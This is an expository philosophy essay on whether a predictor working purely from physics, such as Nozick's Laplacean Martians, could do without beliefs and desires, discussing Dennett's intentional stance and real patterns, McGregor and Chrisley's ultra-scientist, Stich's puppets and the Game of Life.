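# Whether perfect physical prediction of people would make beliefs and desires dispensable

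## Three ways of predicting what people do

Belief-desire psychology, which philosophers also call folk psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they believe and want. People easily overlook its success because they rely on it all day. When a visiting lecturer tells her host by telephone that she will be on the 3 p.m. flight, he infers that she intends to be on it and drives to the airport to meet a woman he may never have seen. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, from whom this example is adapted, remarked in *The Persistence of the Attitudes* (1987) that nobody would ever get wet feet if people could forecast the weather this well. He added that mechanics is no help in finding out where his own body will be next Thursday, and that the way to find out is to ask him.

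A human body is a physical object. A being that knew the exact state of every particle in and around it, and the laws those particles obey, might calculate where the body would be on Thursday without asking anyone. Philosophers call a predictor that can compute the whole future this way, with unlimited computing power, Laplacean, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Philosophers disagree about whether such a predictor would have any use for beliefs and desires, and about what would follow for the rest of us if it had none. The same questions arise for a machine that modelled people neuron by neuron.

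Much of the argument uses terms from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, and called them stances. All three can be used to predict what a man will do when someone throws a brick at him, an example from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991).

The physical stance means predicting a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the man and the brick, this would require tracing the light from the brick to his eyes, and then the chemistry of each signal from the optic nerve to the nerves that move his muscles. Dennett thinks this calculation will always be intractable. People use the physical stance in easier cases. In an example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), a cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long.

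Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Dennett extends the stance to hearts and kidneys, and credits evolution with their design. People have a startle reflex that jerks the head away from anything rushing towards the eyes, and from the design stance one predicts that the man's reflex will work. The prediction fails if something has broken, and one has to go back to the physics for a man with a damaged optic nerve or an alarm clock full of liquid helium.

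The intentional stance means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The man sees the brick, believes it will hit him and doesn't want to get hurt, so he will duck. A child could make this prediction instantly. Unlike a prediction from the reflex, it also adjusts to circumstances. A stuntman who believes the brick is foam rubber may stand still, and so may a father whose daughter is behind him.

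Dennett holds that when the stances give conflicting predictions, a physical prediction is more reliable than a design prediction, and a design prediction is more reliable than an intentional one. But the more reliable prediction usually takes far too much computation. Which stance to use therefore depends on the job. Dennett's original example was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent asks what the best move would be, a programmer who wants to improve it follows the program, and a repairman checks whether it is plugged in. One person can do all three jobs without contradicting himself.

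### The rules of the intentional strategy

In *True Believers*, Dennett set out intentional prediction as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

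Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and a piece of cheese at another. People can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing any research on mice, because they assume that it believes what it sees and wants what a mouse needs.

The working rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People in a room do not normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though they could easily count, because it doesn't affect anything they care about. They do know that a gun is loaded if they watched someone load it, and a witness who later claims ignorance will need an extraordinary explanation. The rule ascribes slightly too much, since people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which need a special account of how they arose. That account consists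 mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly thinks that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of what anyone believes, though he doubts that people could agree on how to count beliefs.

The rule for desires is similar. We start with what people generally want, such as food, comfort, survival and freedom from pain, and add whatever this person believes is good for her or is the best means to something else she wants. A self-destructive desire, like a false belief, needs a special explanation. Speech complicates the rule, because nobody would attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy to someone who had not asked for them, and putting a wish into words often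 makes it more exact.

The predictor first assumes that the person is ideally rational, meaning that she draws every conclusion that matters to her present situation and holds no contradictory beliefs. The predictor then relaxes this assumption where her behaviour shows that it fails.

These rules depend on one another, because what a person believes depends partly on what interests her, and what she wants depends partly on what she believes. Dennett accepted this circularity from the beginning and named three things that constrain it: the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has fitted it to its surroundings. A critic may still suspect that rules this flexible could never turn out wrong. For example, the rule that people generally do what they say they will do, other things being equal, may mean only that they do it unless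 they don't. Fodor answered that geology's generalisations have similar exceptions. A meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it freezes, dries up, or somebody builds a dam, and nobody concludes that geology is empty. His simpler reply seems decisive, because the predictions very often come true and empty generalisations could not produce them.

The intentional strategy's predictions do come true at a coarse level of detail. Nobody can foresee the exact words of a politician's speech, but one can sometimes be very confident that the politician will side with the unions against the party. In a typical chess position, the strategy narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones. Dennett considers this coarseness a strength. Because the predictor ignores how people carry out their actions, she can base one prediction on another and follow the consequences of a political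 scandal through cabinet meetings, news conferences and letters to the editor.

### The lectern

Dennett used the intentional strategy to define believers as well as to predict their behaviour. He proposed that a believer simply is a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively. He also raised an objection to this definition. Suppose a lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this makes the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer.

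His answer was that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose beliefs and desires for it that fit. But for people, animals and computers, it is often the only practical way to make predictions.

How useful the intentional stance is may depend on who is using it. An engineer can understand a simple thermostat completely without supposing that it wants the room to be warm. That supposition helps only people who know less. A Laplacean physicist would be in roughly the same position with human beings. If something has beliefs only when the intentional stance adds predictive power, this physicist would seem to find no believers, and whether you have beliefs would seem to depend on how clever your observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett with a story about Martians who predict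 everything from physics. Dennett agreed that such a result would be intolerable. He replied that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett returned to the lectern example in reply to the philosopher Mark Richard, this time giving more weight to the number of predictions. One successful prediction counts for very little. People differ from lecterns because an observer can make up any number of predictions about them on the spot, and the vast majority come true, far more than chance would allow. This is the better reply, since it does not depend on how the intentional stance compares with rival methods. We could ascribe more desires to the lectern, such as a desire to slide whenever someone pushes it, but each addition would only record what we already expected of furniture.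 Ascribing a few beliefs and desires to a stockbroker yields a great many predictions that nobody had already made, even if a physicist could have reached the same ones by another method. The argument does not address what the physicist would lose by never using the intentional stance.

### What the success of belief-desire psychology shows

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that belief-desire psychology works as a way of predicting people. The quarrel is over why it works.

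Fodor is the strongest realist of the group. He holds that beliefs and desires are states that have content (a belief is true or false, a desire fulfilled or frustrated), cause behaviour, and largely fit the generalisations of common sense. He expects to find them as structures in the brain. Dennett calls his view mild realism. He thinks beliefs and desires are real because the pattern they describe is real, whatever the brain's parts look like. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but which physicists take seriously.

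In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) defends eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist and that a mature neuroscience will replace talk of them. He regards belief-desire psychology as a theory with laws, much like physics. One such law is that if a person desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, then she brings about *q*, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. He grants that the theory has had substantial success but thinks it is radically false.

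W. V. Quine, who influenced Dennett, had taken a more divided position in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine argued that quoting a man's exact words is recording a physical event, almost as one might record a bird call, while reporting what he believes means imagining oneself in his state of mind and saying, in one's own language, what would come naturally there. Quine called this an "essentially dramatic" idiom and noted that people do the same for a mouse. There is no fixed standard for how far such a report may stray from the original. Rival translations of a person's speech can also fit all of his dispositions to speak, so Quine saw no objective fact for the report to get right. He therefore kept a double standard. A strict description of the world would mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, but people would go on talking about beliefs and desires in daily life,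 and Quine did not suggest that they could manage without such talk.

### Three senses of "dispensable"

Quine could hold both halves of that position because "dispensable" covers several different claims. Beliefs and desires may be dispensable for predicting what people do, for understanding people, or for treating them rightly.

Suppose a nurse is about to offer a patient a cup of water, and a scanner predicts, a minute ahead and without error, that his hand will push the cup away. The nurse doesn't need to consider his beliefs and desires to predict that movement. But she still doesn't know why he will refuse. He may think someone has poisoned the water, or he may be keeping a religious fast, so she doesn't know whether to reassure him or come back after sunset.

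Now give her a neurologist's complete causal account of the movement, from the retina to the muscles of the arm, and suppose that Churchland is right and no better explanation exists. She has her explanation, and she still has to find out whether the patient was refusing treatment. Or take away the scanner and the neurologist, and give the ward a fixed rule that staff never press a drink on a patient who pushes it away. The nurse can follow the rule and treat him well without a thought for what he believes or wants, though she can neither predict nor explain what he does. (Whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking about what patients want, so this last kind of independence may not go very deep.)

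Dennett links prediction and explanation more closely than the example does. He agrees that people also use belief-desire psychology to empathise with one another, organise their memories and interpret their emotions, but claims that the power to interpret others depends on the power to predict them. This is plausible for human beings, who have no scanner and must predict others by interpreting them. It is less obviously true of a physically detailed predictor, meaning anything that forecasts behaviour by computing a person's physical or neural states without ascribing beliefs or desires.

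Fodor gave little weight to the idea that psychology is dispensable in principle. He wrote that geology may be dispensable in principle too, since every river is a physical object, but that this is no reason to doubt that rivers erode their banks. He cared about whether we can do without belief-desire psychology in fact, and he argued that we have no idea how to explain ourselves to ourselves in any other terms. This is a good reason for people to keep it, but a much weaker one for a predictor that works from physical detail, which might do without beliefs and desires in fact as well as in principle, at least for forecasting.

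## The Martians who predict everything from physics

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett with a story about visitors from Mars. As Dennett retells it in *True Believers*, the Martians are so intelligent that people are to them what simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict what anyone will do without using the intentional stance or the design stance. Where we see brokers and sell orders on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles, and they can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. Dennett sets quantum indeterminacy aside as a minor complication, so these Martians are Laplacean.

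The objection runs as follows:

1. The Martians can predict everything people do without ascribing beliefs or desires to them.
2. A thing is a believer only if the predictor needs the intentional stance to forecast its behaviour.
3. People are therefore believers for other people but not for the Martians.
4. Whether something has beliefs cannot depend on who is observing it.

The last two statements contradict each other, so at least one premise must be rejected. Dennett himself had suggested the premise about need, since his first answer to the lectern example relied on our having no other practical way to predict people, which is partly a fact about us. An earlier definition of his was even more open to this problem. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes it in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981 (Stich 2011): intentional systems are those whose behaviour "can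 be predicted, and most efficiently predicted" from the intentional stance. Efficiency depends on how much effort a calculation takes the predictor. If calculation takes the Martians no effort, no method is more efficient than any other, and by this definition they would find no intentional systems on Earth.

Dennett accepts that the Martians are conceivable and that belief cannot vary with the observer. So when he replies that the stance's success is objective, he is in effect rejecting the premise about need. His revised account says that something is a believer if the intentional stance would give many reliable predictions of its behaviour if someone adopted it, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

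This is enough to make people believers whatever the Martians do, but it does not show that the Martians miss anything by ignoring the intentional stance. It is also an objective fact that one can learn the time of high tide by asking a fisherman, yet a physicist who calculates the tides from the moon's position misses nothing about the sea by never asking him. Dennett therefore needs a stronger claim. He says that human behaviour contains patterns "describable from the intentional stance, and only from that stance", and that the Martians would miss them if they did not also see us as intentional systems.

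### The stockbroker

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to buy 500 General Motors shares by telephone. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate when he speaks. But the market would have responded in the same way if he had dialled with another finger or spoken with a heavy cold, or if a different broker had placed the order. Dennett argues that if the Martians do not see that indefinitely many physical events could have replaced the actual one without changing what the market did, they have missed a real pattern in what they are watching.

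Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. To understand an internal combustion engine, one has to realise that various devices will screw into the same socket and leave the engine running as before. Society has sockets too, and the many ways of ordering 500 shares all fit the same one. It also has what he calls pivot points, where what people do depends on what they believe or want and not on the countless other differences between them. A bank run would be an example, since the depositors who queue outside are those who think the bank is about to fail, whether they read it in a newspaper or heard it from a neighbour.

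One can read the stockbroker case as a point about causes, since the market responds to the order and not to the particular finger movements. Read as a point about what the Martians would miss, it shows only what they would overlook if they considered just what actually happens, and they need not limit themselves to that. If they can compute the market's course from the movements the broker made, they can also compute it from movements he did not make, and they would find that a great many of these lead to the same trade. Dennett needs the further claim that they could not sort the movements into the right group without thinking of them as orders for shares. Sorting them by their immediate effect on the market would not produce quite the right group, because a broker who says "five hundred" when he means "fifty" has the same effect as one who means "five hundred".

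### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett's other illustration is a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch the same events and try to predict what will happen next. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear" and asks whether he is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. From this, the Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metallic vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive, and that two human beings will get out, one of them carrying a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it. The wording is clumsy because it uses terms that the Martian can check.

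The Martian makes the same prediction, but he needs far more information. He has to know that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoid hitting another vehicle, whose course he has laboriously calculated over some hundreds of metres. He also has to follow a human being out of the car, into a shop and back. The Earthling predicts correctly without knowing about the intersection or the other vehicle. Dennett writes that this would look like magic to the Martian.

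Dennett opened his paper with a tale by W. Somerset Maugham. A servant in Baghdad meets Death in the market, takes her gesture for a threat, and flees to Samarra on his master's horse. Death later explains to the master that she was only surprised to see the man in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. Fatalists think that human affairs follow patterns like this whatever anyone does, and Dennett considers them wrong but almost right. He thinks the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions persist "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" despite traffic, queues and other disturbances.

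Dennett also pointed out a flaw in the contest. A Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats him as someone who has beliefs and wants to win, so it is hard to see how the Martian could overlook the same things in Mrs Gardner. To fix this, Dennett suggested that the Earthling might learn Martian, a language of X-ray modulation, and disguise himself as a Martian, trusting that the aliens are too chauvinistic about other species to suspect him. But Dennett worried that the disguise would hide the story's moral, that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and their fellows.

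When Dennett presented the argument in Oxford, an audience member raised a more damaging objection, that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations. He would then predict the exact X-ray modulations the Earthling would produce, so the forecast could not surprise him. Dennett agreed, but replied in a note that this would only move the mystery. As the Martian wrote down his results, the Earthling's forecast would appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board. The Martian would still be baffled that this chunk of mechanism had produced a true sentence when it was so cut off from the events he had needed to know about.

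The reply changes the subject from prediction to explanation. The Martian has now predicted both the sentence and the car, and he is puzzled that they match. But he would not be puzzled unless he took the modulations to be a true sentence, which he cannot learn from physics alone. The Earthling also had a physical connection to Mr Gardner, whose brain state when he rang his wife helped to cause both the call and the drive home. A Martian could trace one chain of physical events from that brain along the telephone line to the Earthling's ears and another to the steering wheel, and common causes of this kind explain many correlations in physics.

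This does not explain why the match survived everything that happened on the road. The Martian could find out by changing the traffic in his calculations and seeing that the car still arrived. He would then know that the outcome did not depend on the exact traffic, but it is not obvious that he would have learned anything about beliefs.

### The rock on the slope

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue that the contest seems magical because of a restriction on the Martian. Dennett seems to allow him only what they call mechanism-forward reasoning, which means starting from the present state of things and calculating step by step what comes next. A predictor with this restriction would be just as baffled by things that have no minds.

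They imagine a rock at the top of a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. An Earthling glances at the slope and sees nothing the rock could get stuck on, so he knows it will end up at the bottom and predicts that it will cross the line. The Martian simulates every bounce from the exact shapes of the rock and the slope. He finds that the Earthling was right but cannot understand how he managed it knowing so little. The obvious remedy is to let the Martian reason as the Earthling does, from where the rock will end up to where it must pass on the way. He can learn this without any notion of belief or desire.

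Dennett could accept this and say that the falling rock also makes a real pattern, which the Martian overlooks as well. But then the contest does not support his claim about patterns that only the intentional stance can describe. Mr Gardner does differ from the rock, because he can act on a false belief, but the contest does not bring this out. If he wrongly believes that the wine shop is open, he will drive there and find the door locked, whereas a rock rolls down the slope as it is now, wherever the bottom used to be.

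McGregor and Chrisley also accuse Dennett of arguing in a circle, because he defines the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires and defines a believer as anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well. They try to avoid the circle by describing both the thing to be predicted and the reasoning about it in purely physical terms.

### A scientist with no notion of minds

McGregor and Chrisley imagine an "ultra-scientist" who reasons well about physical objects but has no psychological intuitions. They introduce her through the Sally–Anne test, which developmental psychologists give to young children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. While she is away, a doll called Anne moves it to another box. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, young children tend to point to the box it is in now, although Sally should still believe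 it is in the first one. The ultra-scientist cannot answer the question, because she does not understand what "look for" means. If the experimenter instead asks which box the Sally object will move towards, the ultra-scientist says that she has not observed the object enough to know. She would say the same if a human being played Sally.

The ultra-scientist then receives a peculiar blob, one centimetre across, to experiment on. In each trial a machine releases a ball-bearing at the top of a rugged surface, which channels it into one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. The blob starts from the same place on the floor each time. After six seconds the trial ends, and she learns which chute the ball fell through and when, as well as the blob's final position and top speed, but not the path it took. She finds that the ball always falls within five seconds, that in more than 90 per cent of trials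 the blob is directly under the ball's chute within those five seconds, and that the blob never exceeds a certain speed.

She now wants to predict which side of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds. She cannot calculate forwards because she has no idea how the blob works. But she expects it to be under the ball's chute at five seconds, so at three seconds it must be close enough to get there in the remaining two. If its top speed were 2 centimetres a second, it would have to be within 4 centimetres of the chute. The line midway between the chutes is 5 centimetres from each, so the blob would already have to be on the same side as the ball's chute. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. It resembles a boundary value problem in mathematics, where one works out the shape of a curve from its two ends and some constraints on what lies between.

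The method tolerates some unreliability, as McGregor and Chrisley show with a short calculation. Suppose that half of all releases favour the left chute and half the right, that the ball takes the favoured chute 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90 per cent of the time. After a release that favours the left, the blob can go right only if it misses the ball, which happens in 10 per cent of all trials, or if the ball takes the wrong chute, which happens in 1 per cent. So the release favours the left and the blob goes right in at most 11 per cent of all trials. Releases that favour the left make up 50 per cent of trials, so the blob goes left after at least 39/50, or 78 per cent, of them.

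In principle she could predict where the blob ends up without mentioning the ball's destination, because the angle and speed of the release reliably determine the chute. But the surface is so complicated that the releases leading to the left chute would form an arbitrary list of numbers. It is much shorter to say that the blob ends up under the chute the ball falls through.

At this stage the blob has something like a goal but nothing like a belief. For all the scientist knows, a force like magnetism draws it to the ball. Anyone who reasoned about Sally this way would fail the test, because he would expect her to get the marble and so predict that she will go to the box that contains it.

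To get something like a belief, McGregor and Chrisley change the experiment so that the blob can be wrong. The rugged surface now stands inside a lead-lined box, which hangs from a few cables in a vacuum chamber. The ball starts toward chute 1, a door closes the front of the box, and then a magnetic field inside the box diverts the ball to chute 2. From interpolation alone, the scientist would predict that the blob will head for chute 2, where the ball will be. But she believes that physical influences have to travel through space, so whatever affects the blob must first reach its surface. The lead and the vacuum leave the magnetic field no obvious way to do that. She concludes that the blob will move as if the field were off and head for chute 1, which it does in the story.

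Her rule is now that the blob will do whatever would bring it under the ball in the typical situation, unless something that reaches the blob distinguishes the actual situation from the typical one. McGregor and Chrisley identify the typical situation with a belief and being under the ball with a goal. The rule then has the form of belief-desire psychology, in which we expect an agent to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. The scientist has in effect passed the Sally–Anne test using only physics.

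This improves on Dennett's contest because the evidence now includes the kind of mistake that distinguishes Mr Gardner from a rock. It also casts doubt on the claim that such patterns can be described only from the intentional stance, since the ultra-scientist describes one without knowing that the stance exists. McGregor and Chrisley allow that reasoning this way may have given her the concepts of belief and goal without her realising it. They call the argument heuristic and do not say whether the blob really believes anything.

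The ultra-scientist, however, is not Laplacean. One of McGregor and Chrisley's conditions for explaining a system by its goals is that interpolation should be the most practical way to predict it. The scientist, unlike Nozick's Martians, meets this condition because she knows nothing of the blob's insides and can find no pattern in the list of releases. McGregor and Chrisley nearly make this point when they observe that the blob must be clever enough to work out, from the ball's first moments, which chute it will leave by. If the scientist could describe the releases as transparently, she would not need to mention the outcome at all. They leave to future research how a theorist's own limits relate to the abilities of the systems she regards as minds.

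The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) before Dennett's paper appeared in print. He noted that what people know about a thermostat is often best expressed in terms of belief and desire, even though repairmen manage with the design and physical stances. He thought that intentional concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that anyone who extends them further has to improvise. If he was right, whether we are believers for the Martians may have no settled answer, because the Martians never approximate.

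The Martians could still discover everything the ultra-scientist discovers. They would only have to run their calculations with the magnetic field on and then off to see the blob go to chute 1 both times. This supports Dennett's reply to Nozick that the facts are there whether or not anyone uses them, but not his suggestion that the Martians would be mystified.

### Stich's puppets and Dennett's later view

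Nozick's story raises the worry that people might lose their beliefs because an observer has no use for them. Dennett's earlier reply to Stich includes a story about different Martians, which raises the opposite worry, that things without beliefs might acquire them because the intentional stance happens to work. Dennett granted in that reply that a sufficiently startling discovery could upset our assumptions about who is a believer, such as the discovery that some apparent people are "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians".

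Stich answered that by Dennett's own definition this discovery should not trouble anyone. The puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as ever, whatever was in their heads. Yet Stich agrees with Dennett that we would not count them as believers or moral agents. He infers that the concept of belief that matters morally is not a concept of something that merely helps us predict.

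The reply to Nozick doesn't help here, because the intentional stance would work on the puppets for anyone who tried it. A different answer could start from Dennett's argument in *True Believers* that his definition puts heavy demands on what is inside a believer. A simple thermostat could just as well regulate the speed of a train, but a machine with eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and many ways of acting would work properly in only one kind of surroundings. The puppets' behaviour does have this rich organisation behind it, but the organisation belongs to the controllers. One could therefore say that the pattern in a puppet's behaviour is real and that the beliefs behind it are the controllers'. That would preserve the claim that anyone who ignored the pattern would miss something, but Dennett could no longer say that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is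 to being a believer.

Nozick's puzzle does not arise in the same form on Stich's own theory. He takes beliefs to be functional states, meaning states identified by the part they play in causing behaviour. The Martians could look for such states in the brain, and whether they found them would not depend on what they needed for their forecasts. But science might show that the brain has no such organisation, and then nobody would have beliefs. Describing beliefs also still depends on the observer, because Stich holds that we say what someone believes by comparing her state with one that would lead us to say the same thing. Martians who reasoned very differently from us might therefore find the right states in our heads but have no easy way of saying what they were beliefs about.

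Stich prefers this to Dennett's standard of ideal rationality because people fall short of the ideal in familiar ways. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands over the wrong change, we assume that he is not yet good at sums, but an ideally rational agent could not be bad at sums. The Martians would predict the exact amount of his mistake. Dennett accepted that the pattern is imperfect. He wrote in *True Believers* that fatigue, forgetting and malfunction take people beyond what the intentional strategy can describe, and that two different interpretations of someone may sometimes be equally good. He thought that in such cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes, but he insisted that when and why this happens is an objective matter.

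In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) says it was a mistake to let the philosopher Ned Block talk him into being called an instrumentalist, because people then assumed that any argument against instrumentalism refuted him. He also concedes that "mild realism" was at least a tactical mistake as a name for his view. He kept the view but refused to pick another label until metaphysicians could agree about simpler things such as smiles and centres of gravity.

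In the same essay Dennett restated the claim that patterns do not depend on any particular observer. The philosopher John Haugeland had found him wavering between treating a pattern as something that somebody can recognise and treating it as something independent of everybody's abilities. Dennett replied that the mathematical definition of randomness unites the two ideas. A sequence is not random if it has a description shorter than a full list of its items, and any such sequence contains a pattern that some observer could in principle recognise, even if that observer is "the whole universe considered as a potential observer". By recognition he meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently.

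This is a more thorough answer to Nozick than the one Dennett gave in 1981, because it no longer depends on the observer's abilities, whether human or Martian. The definition also admits a very large number of patterns. A complete physical record of the stockbroker's morning would contain regularities in his breathing and in the swing of his office clock's pendulum, and the definition gives the Martians no reason to take more interest in the pattern involving his beliefs.

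## What makes a pattern real if nothing is too hard to compute

Whether the Martians overlook anything depends on what makes a pattern real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that data contain a pattern if they have a description shorter than a full listing, which he calls the bit map. He uses the same definition in his reply to Haugeland. He took it from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and developed it using pictures made of dots. The shorter description only has to exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

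### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars, a pattern he calls bar code. It also flipped some dots at random to the opposite colour, more in some frames than in others. Frame D shows the pattern almost perfectly. In frame F the flips have wiped it out, and readers have to take his word that the same program produced it.

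A bit map of any frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to state the rule and then the exceptions. If the program flips each dot independently with probability *p*, the best code for the exceptions needs on average 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the entropy of a single dot, which measures in bits how uncertain we are whether it follows the rule.

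| Dots flipped | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | none |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits each time, so at 50 per cent the description is slightly longer than the bit map.

These figures assume a good code. Dennett's example lists the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88, …"), and it takes about ten bits to pick out one dot from 900. His list would take 90 bits at 1 per cent noise, but at 10 per cent it would take 900 and save nothing. In frames A and C, which have 25 per cent noise, it would take 2,250. A better code goes through the dots in order and uses 0.415 bits for each dot that follows the rule and 2 bits for each that breaks it, for a total of 730 bits in each of these frames. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly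 conclude that frame A has no pattern, although the bars are plain to see. It therefore matters that a shorter description need only exist, whether or not anyone has found it.

Naming a frame "F" does not give it a short description, because, as Dennett points out, the receiver would need a system with names for all possible frames. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these, so the longest names would take as many bits as the bit map. Few frames have patterns for the same reason. There are far fewer short descriptions than frames, and fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The definition counts both the swing of a pendulum and a stockbroker's beliefs as patterns, but it excludes nearly everything one could print at random.

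A pattern can also be present even if we can't see it. If we cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a hexadecimal digit, the result would look random to us, because groups of four do not line up with bars of ten. A creature with different senses might see the pattern at once.

How much of the noise to describe depends on what one wants. Someone who wants an exact copy has to list every exception. Someone else may be content with "bar code with 25 per cent noise", which takes very few bits but would not allow anyone to rebuild the frame. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses bar code and allows for its errors. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time, his exceptions cost 730 bits and Brown's cost 258, so Brown has the shorter description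 unless his rule takes more than 472 extra bits to state. But Jones may still be getting richer, because his rule is easier to calculate and he can place more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real. (He says something similar about rival interpretations of one person's beliefs.)

The definition depends on the data, not on how they were produced. Frame F was produced by the same orderly process as the others, yet bar code does not shorten its description. Dennett also made frames in which bars appeared without any step specifying where a bar should begin. He scattered black dots in clusters around five positions, then repeatedly picked a vertical run of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. The resulting bars were fairly sharp. He and Churchland think that the neat outlines of belief-desire psychology may arise similarly, without equally neat sentences in the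 brain.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that the definition fails because of this gap between data and causes. He wants to know which patterns are evidence of structures in the world. Any set of measurements is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, and the remainder has causes too. Even if a real structure produces the pattern that compresses some data best, we could keep that structure and change the other influences until a pattern with no such cause compressed the new data better. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

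He is right that compression is a poor guide to causes, as frame F shows. But an arbitrary pattern plus its remainder usually takes more bits than the bit map, so by Dennett's definition it isn't a pattern in those data. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, answers critics who invent perverse examples by saying that nobody should expect the definition alone to decide which patterns are worth attention.

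### The Game of Life

Dennett's next example is a world that a Laplacean, or anyone with enough patience, could predict perfectly. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented this world, the Game of Life, which has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in steps called generations. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on in the next generation. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the only law of physics in the Life world, and under it each generation completely determines the next.

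Some arrangements of cells, such as a square of four, never change. Three cells in a row turn into a column and back forever. The glider is an arrangement of five cells that changes shape and, after four generations, returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal.

Suppose someone wants to know where a glider will be after 400 generations on an otherwise empty board of 200 by 200 cells. From the physical stance, she applies the law to all 40,000 cells 400 times, for a total of 16 million updates. A program that updates only the 25 cells in and around the glider still makes 10,000. Alternatively, she can divide 400 by four and conclude that the glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally. This shortcut is riskier, because it works only if the glider meets nothing on the way.

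People who use such shortcuts begin to talk about different things. Under the law, cells only turn on or off in place, but people who talk about gliders describe objects that travel, collide and disappear. Dennett compares this way of talking to the design stance. Enthusiasts speak of "eaters", for instance, which are arrangements of cells that can destroy a glider in four generations and then return to their own shape.

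In principle one can build a universal computer from such parts, with streams of gliders as its tape. One estimate for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer is about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre a cell. Since a universal computer can run any program, it could play chess against itself. A viewer who didn't know this would see a haze of dots, but one who guessed it could stop following gliders and think about the computer's symbols or, more efficiently still, the chess position. She would look for White's best move and predict that the gliders representing it will appear next. She might be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. But she can make the prediction in her head, while the physical stance requires her to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations,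 or roughly 10¹⁸ updates.

### Saving bits and saving steps

Dennett calls this difference a "scale of compression" and considers it stupendous. But here he is comparing amounts of calculation, whereas he defines a pattern by comparing lengths of description.

A complete record of the glider's 400 generations has 16 million bits. The law takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state (on or off) and the number of its neighbours that are on (zero to eight). Another 16 bits give the glider's position on the board, 4 give its direction and current shape, and 9 give the number of generations. These 47 bits and a short program to apply the law are enough to reproduce the whole record. A description in terms of gliders needs the same position, direction and number of generations, but it replaces the law with the glider's four successive shapes, at 9 bits each, and the rule for how it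 moves. That description is slightly longer, so the concept of a glider saves no bits, although it saves an enormous number of computing steps.

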